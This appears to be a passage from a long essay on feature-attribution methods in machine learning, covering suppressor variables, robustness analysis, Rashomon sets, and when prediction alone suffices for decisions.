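In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what popular methods return for a slightly more general problem, in which the size and correlation of the noise can vary. Most of them credit the suppressor. In one plotted setting, with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best model gives the suppressor as large a weight as the informative feature, so ignoring features with small scores would not reliably exclude suppressors.

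The same methods are easy to apply to f = X₁ + X₂. The table uses X₁ = −1 and X₂ = 2 for methods that explain single predictions.

| Method | What it reports | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of the feature | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | Weights of a local linear imitation | Equal to X₂ | Equal to X₁ |
| Permutation importance | Rise in mean squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
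| Counterfactual | Smallest change that brings the output to 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley, interventional | Share of the prediction | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley, observational | Share of the prediction | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among cases with this value | −0.5 | 0 |
| FIRM | Spread of those averages | 0.71 | 0 |

Only the last three have the property here. All three measure how one feature varies with the model's output across the data, without holding the other features fixed. Haufe and colleagues also list partial dependence plots, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (a method for neural networks) as failures. They add pixel flipping, a common check on other explanations, which removes the supposedly important inputs and measures how much worse the model gets. Removing a suppressor makes a model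 worse, so an explanation that credits one would pass this check.

Their paper claims that this makes the methods unsuitable for three purposes. In diagnosis, a doctor who sees credit given to an irrelevant feature may reject a sound model. In scientific discovery, a credited gene may have nothing to do with the disease. Someone trying to improve an outcome may act on a feature that cannot affect it. In their view, all three purposes need information about the data-generating process, which a description of the model's function does not contain. They extend the criticism to models simple enough for people to read, such as X₁ + X₂, whose weights are visible but still misleading.

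### Whether the model uses the suppressor

One objection to giving X₂ a score of zero is that the model, f = X₁ + X₂, uses X₂. Without X₂, the best available prediction is ½X₁, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. A score of zero would therefore misrepresent the model, and a developer who believed it might delete a feature the model needs.

Two popular axioms support this objection. Under *Dummy*, which Sundararajan and Najmi defend, a feature gets no credit if changing it never changes the output. Under *Sensitivity*, if two inputs differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get some credit. The inputs (−1, 0) and (−1, 2) differ only in X₂, and the model returns −1 for one and 1 for the other. Sensitivity therefore requires credit for X₂, which the SAP forbids. No attribution method can satisfy both for this model, so refining the methods cannot settle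 the dispute.

Haufe and colleagues answer that the example casts doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature. They are right that the output is independent of X₂. When X₂ rises from 2 to 3 in the world, X₁ falls from −1 to −2 and the output stays at 1. But if someone edits the input, changing X₂ from 2 to 3 and leaving X₁ at −1, the output rises to 2. Interventional Shapley values accurately describe the effect of this edit.

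The distinction matters for checks on discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a Lasso on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Observational values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that this could lead people in an audit to believe that a model depends on a feature it does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues consider the same behaviour useful, because credit for an excluded feature can reveal that the model relies on it indirectly through its correlates. Both are right, since an auditor may want to know either whether sex is among the inputs or whether the scores vary with sex.

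The difference between those questions is especially important for suppressors. Suppose X₂ is sex in the formula X₁ + X₂ (the arithmetic is the same if it takes only two values). Sex is an input and receives large credit, but the predictions do not vary with it. If an auditor has it removed, the model becomes ½X₁, which equals ½Y − ½X₂, so the predictions then vary with sex. The explanation described the model correctly, but an auditor who acted on it without knowing how the data arose would create the dependence they wanted to prevent.

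A weakness of the SAP is that it can deny credit to features that matter only in combination. In an example from *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips, and Y is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither feature alone is associated with Y, but together they determine it. Under the SAP, neither would get credit, even if the two flips were the only causes of Y. This is awkward for a standard meant to serve scientific discovery, where Haufe and colleagues themselves mention diseases that depend on interactions among several genes. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that looking at one feature at a time is not enough.

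Reporting where a feature's predictive value comes from would be better than deciding whether it deserves credit at all. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, split the loss of accuracy from removing a feature into three parts: the feature's contribution alone, its interactions with the other features, and its statistical dependence on them. In their example of house prices, longitude and latitude help little in predicting the price separately but help a lot together. Closeness to the ocean is informative alone, but the two coordinates can replace it.

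The method distinguishes between the suppressor and the coin flip, but the SAP treats them alike. Removing the suppressor X₂ from X₁ + X₂ reduces the explained variance by half, entirely because of X₂'s dependence on X₁. Removing one coin eliminates all the explained variance, entirely because of interaction. Neither feature contributes anything alone. A scientist could therefore treat the coin as a candidate cause and the suppressor as a correction, though the split is statistical and cannot prove either.

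Haufe and colleagues are right that discovery and intervention require more than the model's function, as the breakfast example shows, but their claim is too broad for diagnosis, the third purpose they list. A developer checking whether a patient identification number has slipped into the inputs needs only an explanation that is true to the model. The developer cannot tell from the function, however, whether relying on a feature is a fault. Haufe and colleagues partly concede this. They contrast a regulator worried about a protected attribute, a doctor worried about features without biological relevance, and a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, and write that "No single explanation can be the answer to all three questions".

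### Methods that bring in the data

Several recent methods try to keep suppressors out of explanations. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend Pattern to complicated models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from the weights of a local imitation such as LIME's. It then takes real data near the case and measures how each feature varies with the imitation's output. In their toy example, the target depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign, and the features are

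x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

LIME, SHAP and the gradient all credit x₃, which contains only the noise d, but PatternLocal gives it almost no credit. PatternLocal also consistently beat the other methods on benchmark images that hide small shapes in noise.

PatternLocal's credit for x₁ and x₂ is sensible, but it violates the SAP taken literally, because neither feature alone is associated with the target. The derivation also assumes that the noise has the same correlations near the case being explained as in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood these correlations fade, and PatternLocal's scores approach the weights it started from, including the suppressor's weight.

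Gjølbye and colleagues use the model's output in this calculation, not the true target, because using the target would explain the task instead of the model. That keeps some connection to the model, but a zero for x₃ still does not mean the model could work without x₃.

Martin and Haufe go further and give up on explaining a particular model. Their cc-Shapley values measure how much a feature says about the target itself when the other features are set by intervention in a causal model:

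I(Xⱼ) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here do(S) means fixing the features in S from outside, so their usual causes no longer affect them. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, breakfast no longer affects it, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and gets no credit. Breakfast still affects how much credit glucose gets, because knowing what the patient ate makes the reading easier to interpret.

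In a second, simulated diabetes example, observational Shapley values make a high BMI appear to lower the risk, and cc-Shapley values restore the expected direction. In real measurements of eight proteins, PKC has a slight positive association with the target protein when considered alone. Observational Shapley values make its role appear mixed or even negative, while cc-Shapley values keep it positive.

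This definition requires knowing which variables cause which. Martin and Haufe recovered the causal graph from data alone in simulations with linear relations and suitable noise, but they say this usually takes expert knowledge. The credits also no longer have to add up to the prediction. When Y = 1 and X₂ = 2, the definition gives 0.25 to X₁ and 0 to X₂, although the model's output is 1. That is acceptable in a study of the data, but it would leave most of the score unexplained for a rejected applicant who wants a full account of it.

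### Tests on watermarks and correlated features

Outside small examples, attributions can be unreliable guides to both the model and the data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark, so the mark was informative. In another, half of each group carried it, and in a third, none did. Networks trained on the first version used the mark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 on photographs where the mark was uninformative.

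Five popular attribution methods gave the watermark hardly more credit in the networks that exploited it than in those that did not, although the difference should have been large if attributions reflected what a network had learned. The presence of the mark in the test photograph explained more than 45% of the variation in the credit given to that area, while whether the mark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector.

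Some of the credit given to the watermark may have been correct. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.85 on those where most dogs and few cats had the mark, so the unfamiliar mark affected their predictions. A network trained on the balanced photographs may also need the marked area to cancel out the mark. But neither effect explains why credit differed so little between networks that treated the mark so differently. At least for images, a bright patch on an attribution map is weak evidence that the model has learned a shortcut.

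A similar problem arises with tabular data. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features from a known linear rule. They fitted four kinds of model and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. The rankings matched the true order almost perfectly when the features were independent. When the features were mildly correlated (typically 0.2), the median rank agreement over 500 runs usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement in some runs was negative.

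Cickovic and Serafino's experiment shows that a feature ranking from one model can be a poor guide to the process that generated the data, even when that process is as simple as a weighted sum. They conclude instead that the methods obscure what drives a model, but they checked the rankings against the rule that generated the data, not against the fitted models. A ranking could disagree with that rule because the method misdescribed the model, or because it correctly described a model that divided the weight among correlated features differently from the rule.

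In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) estimate Shapley values from a table of inputs and predictions, without access to the model that made the predictions. They trained their system on artificial data sets, after fitting a small neural network to each one and computing that network's SHAP values. The system performed about as well as simpler ones that were given between two and ten correct explanations from the model being explained.

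They describe the results as true to the data, arguing that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so the right set cannot be identified from predictions alone. But the system learned from explanations of models, and those explanations credit suppressors. It estimates the explanation that a typical model for such data would get. An applicant could not use it to learn which features her lender's model uses, and a scientist could not assume that the highlighted features are related to the outcome.

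## Agreement between models as evidence of a real pattern

One way to check whether an explanation of a single model reflects the data is to train other models, explain those too, and see whether the explanations match. If a neural network, a random forest and a linear formula all put debt at the top, debt's position is less likely to be an accident of the formula. Hancox-Li built an argument on this idea:

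1. A result that people reach in several ways, at least partly independent of one another, is more likely to reflect reality than a result they reach in only one way.
2. An explanation is a result in this sense, because a modelling process produces it.
3. An explanation that several partly independent models or methods yield is therefore more likely to reflect a real pattern.
4. So anyone who wants explanations to reveal real patterns should require them to be robust, meaning that several such models or methods yield them.

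The requirement applies to explanations, not predictions. In the cases that concern Hancox-Li, the models' predictions already match but their explanations don't. He treats robustness as a sign that a pattern is real, not as what makes it real, so the last step is slightly too strong. An explanation that only one good model in ten produces may still be correct, but a researcher would need to support it in another way, such as by running an experiment.

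### Independent lies

The idea comes from biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that no manageable model of a living population can be as general, realistic and precise as we would like, so every usable model contains false simplifications. He proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all lead to a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called such a result a robust theorem.

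One of his robust theorems was that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats, from another with a continuous range of environments, and from a third that included genetics.

He also gave an example of a theorem that fails the test. A standard equation for population growth is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r its natural rate of increase and K the number of animals the environment can support. One can derive from it that species with a high r have smaller populations on average. Another biologist, Leigh, got the same result from a quite different model of predators and prey. Levins still refused to accept it as a biological fact, because in both models a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which may not be true of real species. A small addition to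 the equation can even reverse the result. If outside predators remove a constant fraction p of the animals per unit of time, the equation gains the term −px and the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, that is 500 animals when r = 0.2 but 800 when r = 0.5. The two original models had agreed because they shared a questionable assumption.

The philosopher William Wimsatt later described robustness more generally as triangulation by independent means. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni extended his account to economics, where it is usually hard to tell which of a model's idealisations are harmful. They call a theorem "derivationally robust" if it can be derived in several independent ways, and Hancox-Li took his definition of a robust explanation from their work.

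### What the multiplication assumes

Part of the case for robustness is that several independent methods mislead only if they all fail, so their chances of error multiply. Three methods that are each wrong 20% of the time are all wrong in only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. In a single method with several steps, the chances of error roughly add up, because the method fails if any step fails. Three steps that each go wrong 10% of the time give a wrong result about 27% of the time.

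This multiplication is valid only if the methods fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a flaw in the shared data that misleads every method. To keep each method's overall error at 20%, let each be wrong one time in nine when the data are sound. The probability that n methods are all wrong is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ

For three methods this is 10.1%, and no number of further methods can bring it below 10%.

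Under these assumptions, complete agreement among many methods can be a bad sign. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether debt raises the risk of default, and suppose both answers are equally likely at the outset. If three independent methods agree, they are right 98% of the time. With the possible flaw in the data, three methods that agree are right 86% of the time, ten 73%, and twenty only 46%. Twenty methods that each err one time in nine would all be right less than 10% of the time, so when they all agree, a shared flaw in the data is the more likely explanation.

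Models trained on one lender's records share any flaws in those records. If the data omit rents, for example, postcode would appear important in a neural network, a random forest and a formula, although northerners default no more often than southerners. Hancox-Li notes that independence is complex and leaves open in what sense equally accurate models are independent of one another, but the strength of his argument depends on the answer.

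### Whether agreement adds evidence

Philosophers had already argued about this over Levins's work. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, held that a result's robustness is irrelevant to how well evidence confirms it, because deriving it again from other assumptions adds no observations. Lehtinen, in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, accepts this for direct evidence but replies that a model usually has many other results, and that evidence for those can indirectly support the robust one. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, repeated that an inference is more reliable when several models jointly support it, a claim he had thought too obvious to argue for in 1966. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* takes a middle position, calling robustness analysis a tool for "if not confirmation,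 then something near enough".

The economist Robert Sugden objected that robustness analysis only compares models with each other and so cannot show how any of them relates to the world. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009) answer in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results* that a model helps people reason from assumptions to conclusions, and that comparing models tests how reliable that reasoning is.

Other critics have focused on whether the models are independent. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* explains that if the simplifying assumptions of different models depend on each other, they can cause similar errors, and the models may agree on something false. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that models are rarely independent in the required way, and Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) responded by clarifying their account in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*. Harris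 (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the probabilistic independence their account relies on is not feasible. She constructs a more plausible version of their argument and finds that it also fails in most if not all cases.

Hancox-Li considers such doubts less worrying for machine learning, because its models are built on data and not just on theoretical assumptions. This only partly answers the doubts, because the data are evidence but a second model trained on the same records adds no more of it. Lehtinen reports that the philosopher James Woodward distinguishes derivational robustness, which concerns conclusions from different theoretical models, from inferential robustness, which concerns conclusions from a set of data under different assumptions. Machine-learning explanations fit the inferential kind better. When they agree, a researcher can be more confident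 that the result does not depend on the type of model, which is useful because the choice of model is often arbitrary. But agreement does not protect against flaws in the records.

### Why accurate models disagree

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name *Rashomon effect* to the existence of many equally accurate but different models for the same data. It comes from a film by Akira Kurosawa in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given kind whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, write it as

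R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

where F is the kind of model, L(f) the error of model f on data kept out of training, L* the lowest error that any model in F achieves, and ε the margin.

Correlated features are one reason why such sets can be large. Suppose that a measure of financial distress depends equally on a borrower's debt and on her monthly repayments, plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.95. A model of the form

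a × debt + (1 − a) × repayments

then has a mean squared error of

0.5 + 0.1 × (a − 0.5)²

if the noise-free rule is ½ debt + ½ repayments. The best model has a = 0.5 and an error of 0.5. A model that uses only debt, or only repayments, has an error of 0.525, which is just 5% worse. Faithful explanations of these two models would contradict each other about which feature matters, and a small sample might not reveal which model was better. If the features were uncorrelated, dropping one would double the error.

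Noise and limited data have a similar effect, because they make it harder to tell good models apart. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, adds developers' choices to these causes. Some choices are deliberate, some follow convention, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed used in training. But developers who follow convention and use the same popular components tend to get models that behave alike, so two banks' models might agree only because both banks followed the same conventions.

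Apicella and colleagues measured how much neural networks differ when only the randomness in their training changes. On each of five data sets, they trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, in the order of the training data, in dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training), or in all three. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, networks of similar accuracy disagreed about the label of up to half the test images. Even when two networks predicted the same class, attribution methods could highlight different features. On tabular data, the overlap in highlighted features was generally lowest between networks with different initial weights. Changing only the data order or the dropout often produced larger Rashomon sets whose members agreed more, but those networks had all started from the same weights and were probably less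 independent. The number of models that agree is therefore a poor measure of how much support an explanation has.

Models that behave identically can still have different explanations. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks to choose actions step by step and verified that some of them behaved identically throughout the task. The feature attributions of these networks still differed, and watching them perform the task could not have shown which features mattered.

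As Hancox-Li reports, Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin built a Rashomon set in 2019 for the recidivism data associated with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Criminal history mattered less in models where race mattered more, and vice versa. A correct description of one model in which race has little importance would therefore not show that race is unimportant in the data. The trade-off suggests that race and criminal history carry overlapping information in these records, but it does not explain why they overlap.

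### Describing the whole set

An analyst can report on all the good models instead of choosing one. *Model class reliance*, a method by Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici, gives a range for each feature. It starts with a ratio for a single model:

reliance = error after shuffling the feature / original error

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling the feature does not increase the model's error. The method then reports the lowest and highest reliance in the Rashomon set. In the example of debt and repayments, the reliance on debt is 1 for the model that ignores it, 2 for the best model and 4.7 for the model that uses only debt. With a margin of 5%, the range is therefore 1 to 4.7 for both debt and repayments. If the lower end were well above 1, every good model of this kind would rely on the feature. That would be more informative than one model's score, though a suppressor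 variable could also produce it.

Separate ranges for each feature can hide trade-offs between them. Both ranges here start at 1 because a good model can ignore either feature alone, but a model that ignored both would be far less accurate. Dong and Rudin's *variable importance cloud* plots every good model as a point, with one coordinate for its reliance on each feature. This plot would show the trade-off between race and criminal history.

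The *Rashomon importance distribution*, which Jon Donnelly and colleagues introduced in 2023, also accounts for chance variation in the data. It resamples the records many times, finds the good models for each resample, and shows how a feature's importance varies across all of these models. If a feature stays important throughout, its importance does not depend on one model or a few unusual records. But every resample comes from the same records, so an error that affects all the records would remain.

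Rudin considers having many good models an advantage, because an expert can then add constraints to a model without making it less accurate. For example, a credit officer might require that the risk score never fall as debt rises. Hancox-Li sees having many good models as a lack of robustness, and therefore of evidence for any one explanation. He accepts that an expert's constraints can help if they reflect reality. But when many features are causally entangled, he doubts that experts know enough to identify the model closest to the truth, and an organisation may then pick the explanation that looks best.

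These views conflict less than they seem to, because someone can have good reasons to use a model without good evidence that its explanation is true of the world. An expert may also contribute knowledge from outside the training data, which agreement between models cannot provide. But a lender that has forced the model's score to rise with debt cannot then cite the model as evidence that debt raises the risk.

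### Small changes in the input

"Robustness" can also mean that an explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola tested this in 2018 by making small changes to the inputs of non-linear models. According to Hancox-Li, the models' outputs stayed stable, but the explanations from LIME and SHAP often changed drastically.

Such instability means that one model's explanations differ between two similar inputs, while the Rashomon effect concerns how two models' explanations of the same input differ. Either can occur without the other. A linear formula has the same weights for every applicant, so an explanation that lists the weights is stable, even if an equally accurate formula has very different weights. Now suppose that a state benefit ends at an income of $20,000 and that debt is much harder to repay without the benefit. All good models might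 capture this, and their explanations would agree but differ sharply between applicants who earn $19,900 and $20,100.

Hancox-Li gives three reasons to worry about unstable explanations. First, measurements are never exact, so a small error in the recorded income could change the reasons someone receives. Second, a complex model normally treats similar inputs in similar ways, so explanations that differ greatly between similar inputs may not describe it well. Third, similar events in the world usually have similar explanations, except in a few "chaotic" systems. The benefit threshold is another exception, so instability is a reason to examine an explanation more closely, but not proof that it is wrong. The explanation method may also cause the instability. LIME relies on random samples, so its result can change even when the model and the input stay the same.

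### Explanations presented as findings

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) examines how researchers use explanations and how often explanations match the process behind the data. The 2026 version covers 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, of which 42.5% presented explanations of a model as facts about the real outcome. One study, for instance, used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the others. Nearly all the studies (97.8%) used explanations to judge how important features were, and 75.4% to judge the direction of an effect.

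A paper that made no causal claim could still count as a misuse if it stated that a feature "is associated with" a higher outcome without limiting the statement to the model. Human reviewers and the language model GPT-5.2 both labelled the papers, and the researchers re-examined the cases where the labels differed. The 42.5% is not a precise estimate for business research as a whole, because the general search stopped at 150 suitable papers. The labelling rules are also unclear in one place, because they require a severity score of 4 but the scale in the published instructions ends at 3.

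To see whether such readings are justified, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each, using rules they had written themselves. The data sets had 10, 20 or 30 features, a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1, and up to ten squared terms and ten interactions. For each one, the researchers searched several families of models for the best, explained it with SHAP and LIME, and compared the explanations with the true rule on two measures:

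- *Direction alignment.* They raised or lowered one feature, left the others alone, and checked whether its attribution moved the same way as the true outcome. The score is the share of checks that came out right.
- *Strength alignment.* They ranked the features by importance, once for the trained model and once for the true rule, using the same explanation method for both. The score is the rank correlation 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks.

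Both scores were high on average, and SHAP generally recovered direction better than LIME. But some data sets scored much lower, and in the worst cases SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which for direction is no better than chance. Someone working with real data does not know the true rule, so they cannot tell directly whether their data set is one of the bad cases.

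More accurate models had better explanations. When accuracy rose by five percentage points, SHAP's direction alignment rose by 0.104 on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good explanations. "Necessary" is too strong, because a model can learn the real relationship well and still make many wrong predictions when the outcome itself is noisy. In their own introductory example, a model reached only 72% accuracy, which they attribute largely to noise.

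"Not sufficient" has better support. For each data set, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, and used SHAP to rank each model's features. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. On average, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest rank was about 10% of the number of features.

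Correlation between features lowered the accuracy of explanations more than any other property of the data. Squared terms and interactions also lowered it, while the number of features made almost no difference. The simulation may understate the problem, because each data set had only one pair of deliberately correlated features and real data often have many. On the other hand, when the correlation was 1, the two features were identical, so no analysis of the data alone could tell which one the rule used.

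### Agreement as a warning signal

Wang and colleagues then tested whether agreement among the ten models indicated that an explanation was correct. They measured how often the models made the same predictions and how similar their importance rankings were, and correlated both with the alignment scores.

| Method | What the models agree on | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
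|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

When the models' explanations agreed, the importance ranking was usually closer to the truth. For SHAP, this agreement accounts for about 63% of the variation in strength alignment (0.792 squared) but, as expected, only 11% of the variation in direction alignment, because the measure of agreement compares rankings and ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. If ten models all rank debt first, that is little evidence that more debt means more risk.

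Even the 63% comes from favourable conditions. The simulated records had no missing features or measurement errors, so no hidden flaw could mislead all ten models together. Agreement is likely to be weaker evidence of a true pattern in real records. The true rankings also came from applying SHAP or LIME to the true rule, so a distortion that affected the true rankings and the models' rankings equally would not have lowered the score.

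Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, because conflicting rankings cannot all be right about the data, regardless of the quality of the records. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend treating low agreement as a warning.

It is less clear whether averaging the explanations helps. The main text of the paper reports that averaging over the ten models improved SHAP's direction alignment, but the appendix reports that averaging made it significantly worse. Both report that some misalignment remains. Checking many models also takes a lot of computation. The SHAP calculations for the whole project took about 28 days on an 80-core server, even though the researchers explained only 100 test cases per model, plus altered copies of them.

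The explanation method can itself create agreement. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models from six families to predict house prices in California and the quality of red wines. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. SHAP ranked different features first for two models in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. LIME did so in 3% and less than 1%. Both methods were applied to the same models, so the difference came from the methods. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether LIME correctly found that one feature dominates or smoothed over real differences between the models.

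Disagreement between models' explanations can also be artificial. Where SHAP gave two models different top features, Spieker and colleagues checked whether each model responded more strongly to its own top feature than the other model did. This was not true in 76% of these cases for houses and 66% for wine, so many of the differences between explanations did not match differences in how the models behaved.

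All 16 of the accurate house-price models used the same technique, gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees. The other five model families had errors too large to qualify. Selecting for accuracy therefore removed much of the variety that makes agreement between models informative. A wider error margin would restore some of that variety, but only by admitting less accurate models. Data collected separately, by another lender or in another city, would provide a more independent check without lowering the standard of accuracy.

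## When prediction alone is enough

A lender that only wants to know which applicants will default may see no reason to pay for data from another city. Its use of the model is *purely predictive*, meaning that only the correctness of the model's outputs matters to it. Hancox-Li concedes that the model need not reflect anything real for such users, but only if they care about nothing except its predictions, and only for the model in its current form. Both restrictions exclude more uses than one might expect.

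### Predicting and explaining

Statisticians made a similar distinction before explainable AI existed. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes, and gave data analysis two goals, to predict the outcomes of future inputs and to learn how nature connects inputs with outcomes. Most statisticians (98%, by his estimate) began by assuming what was in the box, such as a linear equation plus noise. A minority treated its contents as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well. Breiman sided with the minority and warned the majority that their conclusions were "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

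One of Breiman's consulting projects was purely predictive. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which compounds contained chlorine, without paying a chemist to study each compound's mass spectrum (a record of the fragments it breaks into). Breiman used 25,000 known compounds to build a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about spectra. On 5,000 other compounds, the tree was right 95% of the time, both for those with chlorine and for those without.

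Breiman still wanted to learn about nature, since he thought accurate algorithms could also yield better information about it. Even so, Judea Pearl recalled in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he was unhappy with how heavily Breiman's paper stressed prediction.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defined explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling as their use to predict new observations. Researchers in many fields assume that a model good at the first task will be good at the second. Shmueli traced part of the difference to a standard formula:

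expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise causes prediction error even if the model is perfect. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and variance comes from estimating it on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict may accept more bias if that reduces variance by more.

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a regression estimates one coefficient as almost exactly 1 and another as 4, give or take 10. Suppose that 4 is the second feature's true effect, that 10 is the standard error, and that the features are uncorrelated. When the second feature equals 1, using its estimated coefficient adds 10² = 100 to the expected squared error, while leaving the feature out adds only 4² = 16. The model that predicts better therefore omits a real cause, and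 an accurate explanation of that model would assign the cause no importance.

The model that predicts best is not always the one that explains best. Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, fitted 1,728,000 models to 28,800 simulated data sets to test when prediction can substitute for explanation. They found that it can do so safely only if the candidate models are already sufficiently consistent with the true causal structure.

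### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the distinction to decisions. One person sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. Another faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Both care about rain, but only the second needs to know what causes it. If X₀ is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the value of doing slightly more of X₀ is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (evaluated at Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

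The first term is the action's direct benefit, which depends on how much it rains. The second is the benefit from changing the rain. Umbrellas don't affect rain, so their second term is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain. If someone would pay $1 to avoid carrying an umbrella and $5 to avoid getting wet, it makes sense to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20%. Any forecast with the right probabilities is enough for that decision, even one based on signs that don't cause rain, such as an aching knee.

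Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who soon dies of something else. They trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the share was 43.5% in the paper's table but 56% in its text. In a simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients avoided 10,512 futile operations but also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

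People can use the forecasts without knowing why these patients die. But Kleinberg and colleagues needed causal knowledge to treat the decision to operate as a prediction problem, because a predictive model can't show whether an action affects the outcome. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had the most to gain from a new joint, using signs such as physiotherapy and visits to a doctor for joint pain, and found no significant difference between them and lower-risk patients.

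### Five conditions

If only the predictions matter, the user must have no need to know what an action would change, and nobody else may have a claim to reasons. The predictions must also be correct when people use them, not just when developers test them. And the model has to stay as it is. This gives five conditions, illustrated here with loans:

1. **The decision depends only on the forecast.** A lender with fixed terms needs only each applicant's chance of default. If it charges risky applicants more interest, it also needs to know how many extra defaults the higher rate will cause.
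2. **The conditions of use match those of training.** A model fitted in one city may fail in another, or in a recession.
3. **Acting on the forecasts does not undo what the model learned.** If applicants find out that the score counts only debts at banks, they may borrow from relatives instead, and recorded debt will become a worse guide to default.
4. **Nobody has a claim to reasons.** A refused applicant may have one, even if the forecast was right.
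5. **Nobody plans to revise the model.** Engineers who want a better version need to know which relationships it could exploit, so Hancox-Li does not extend the concession to them.

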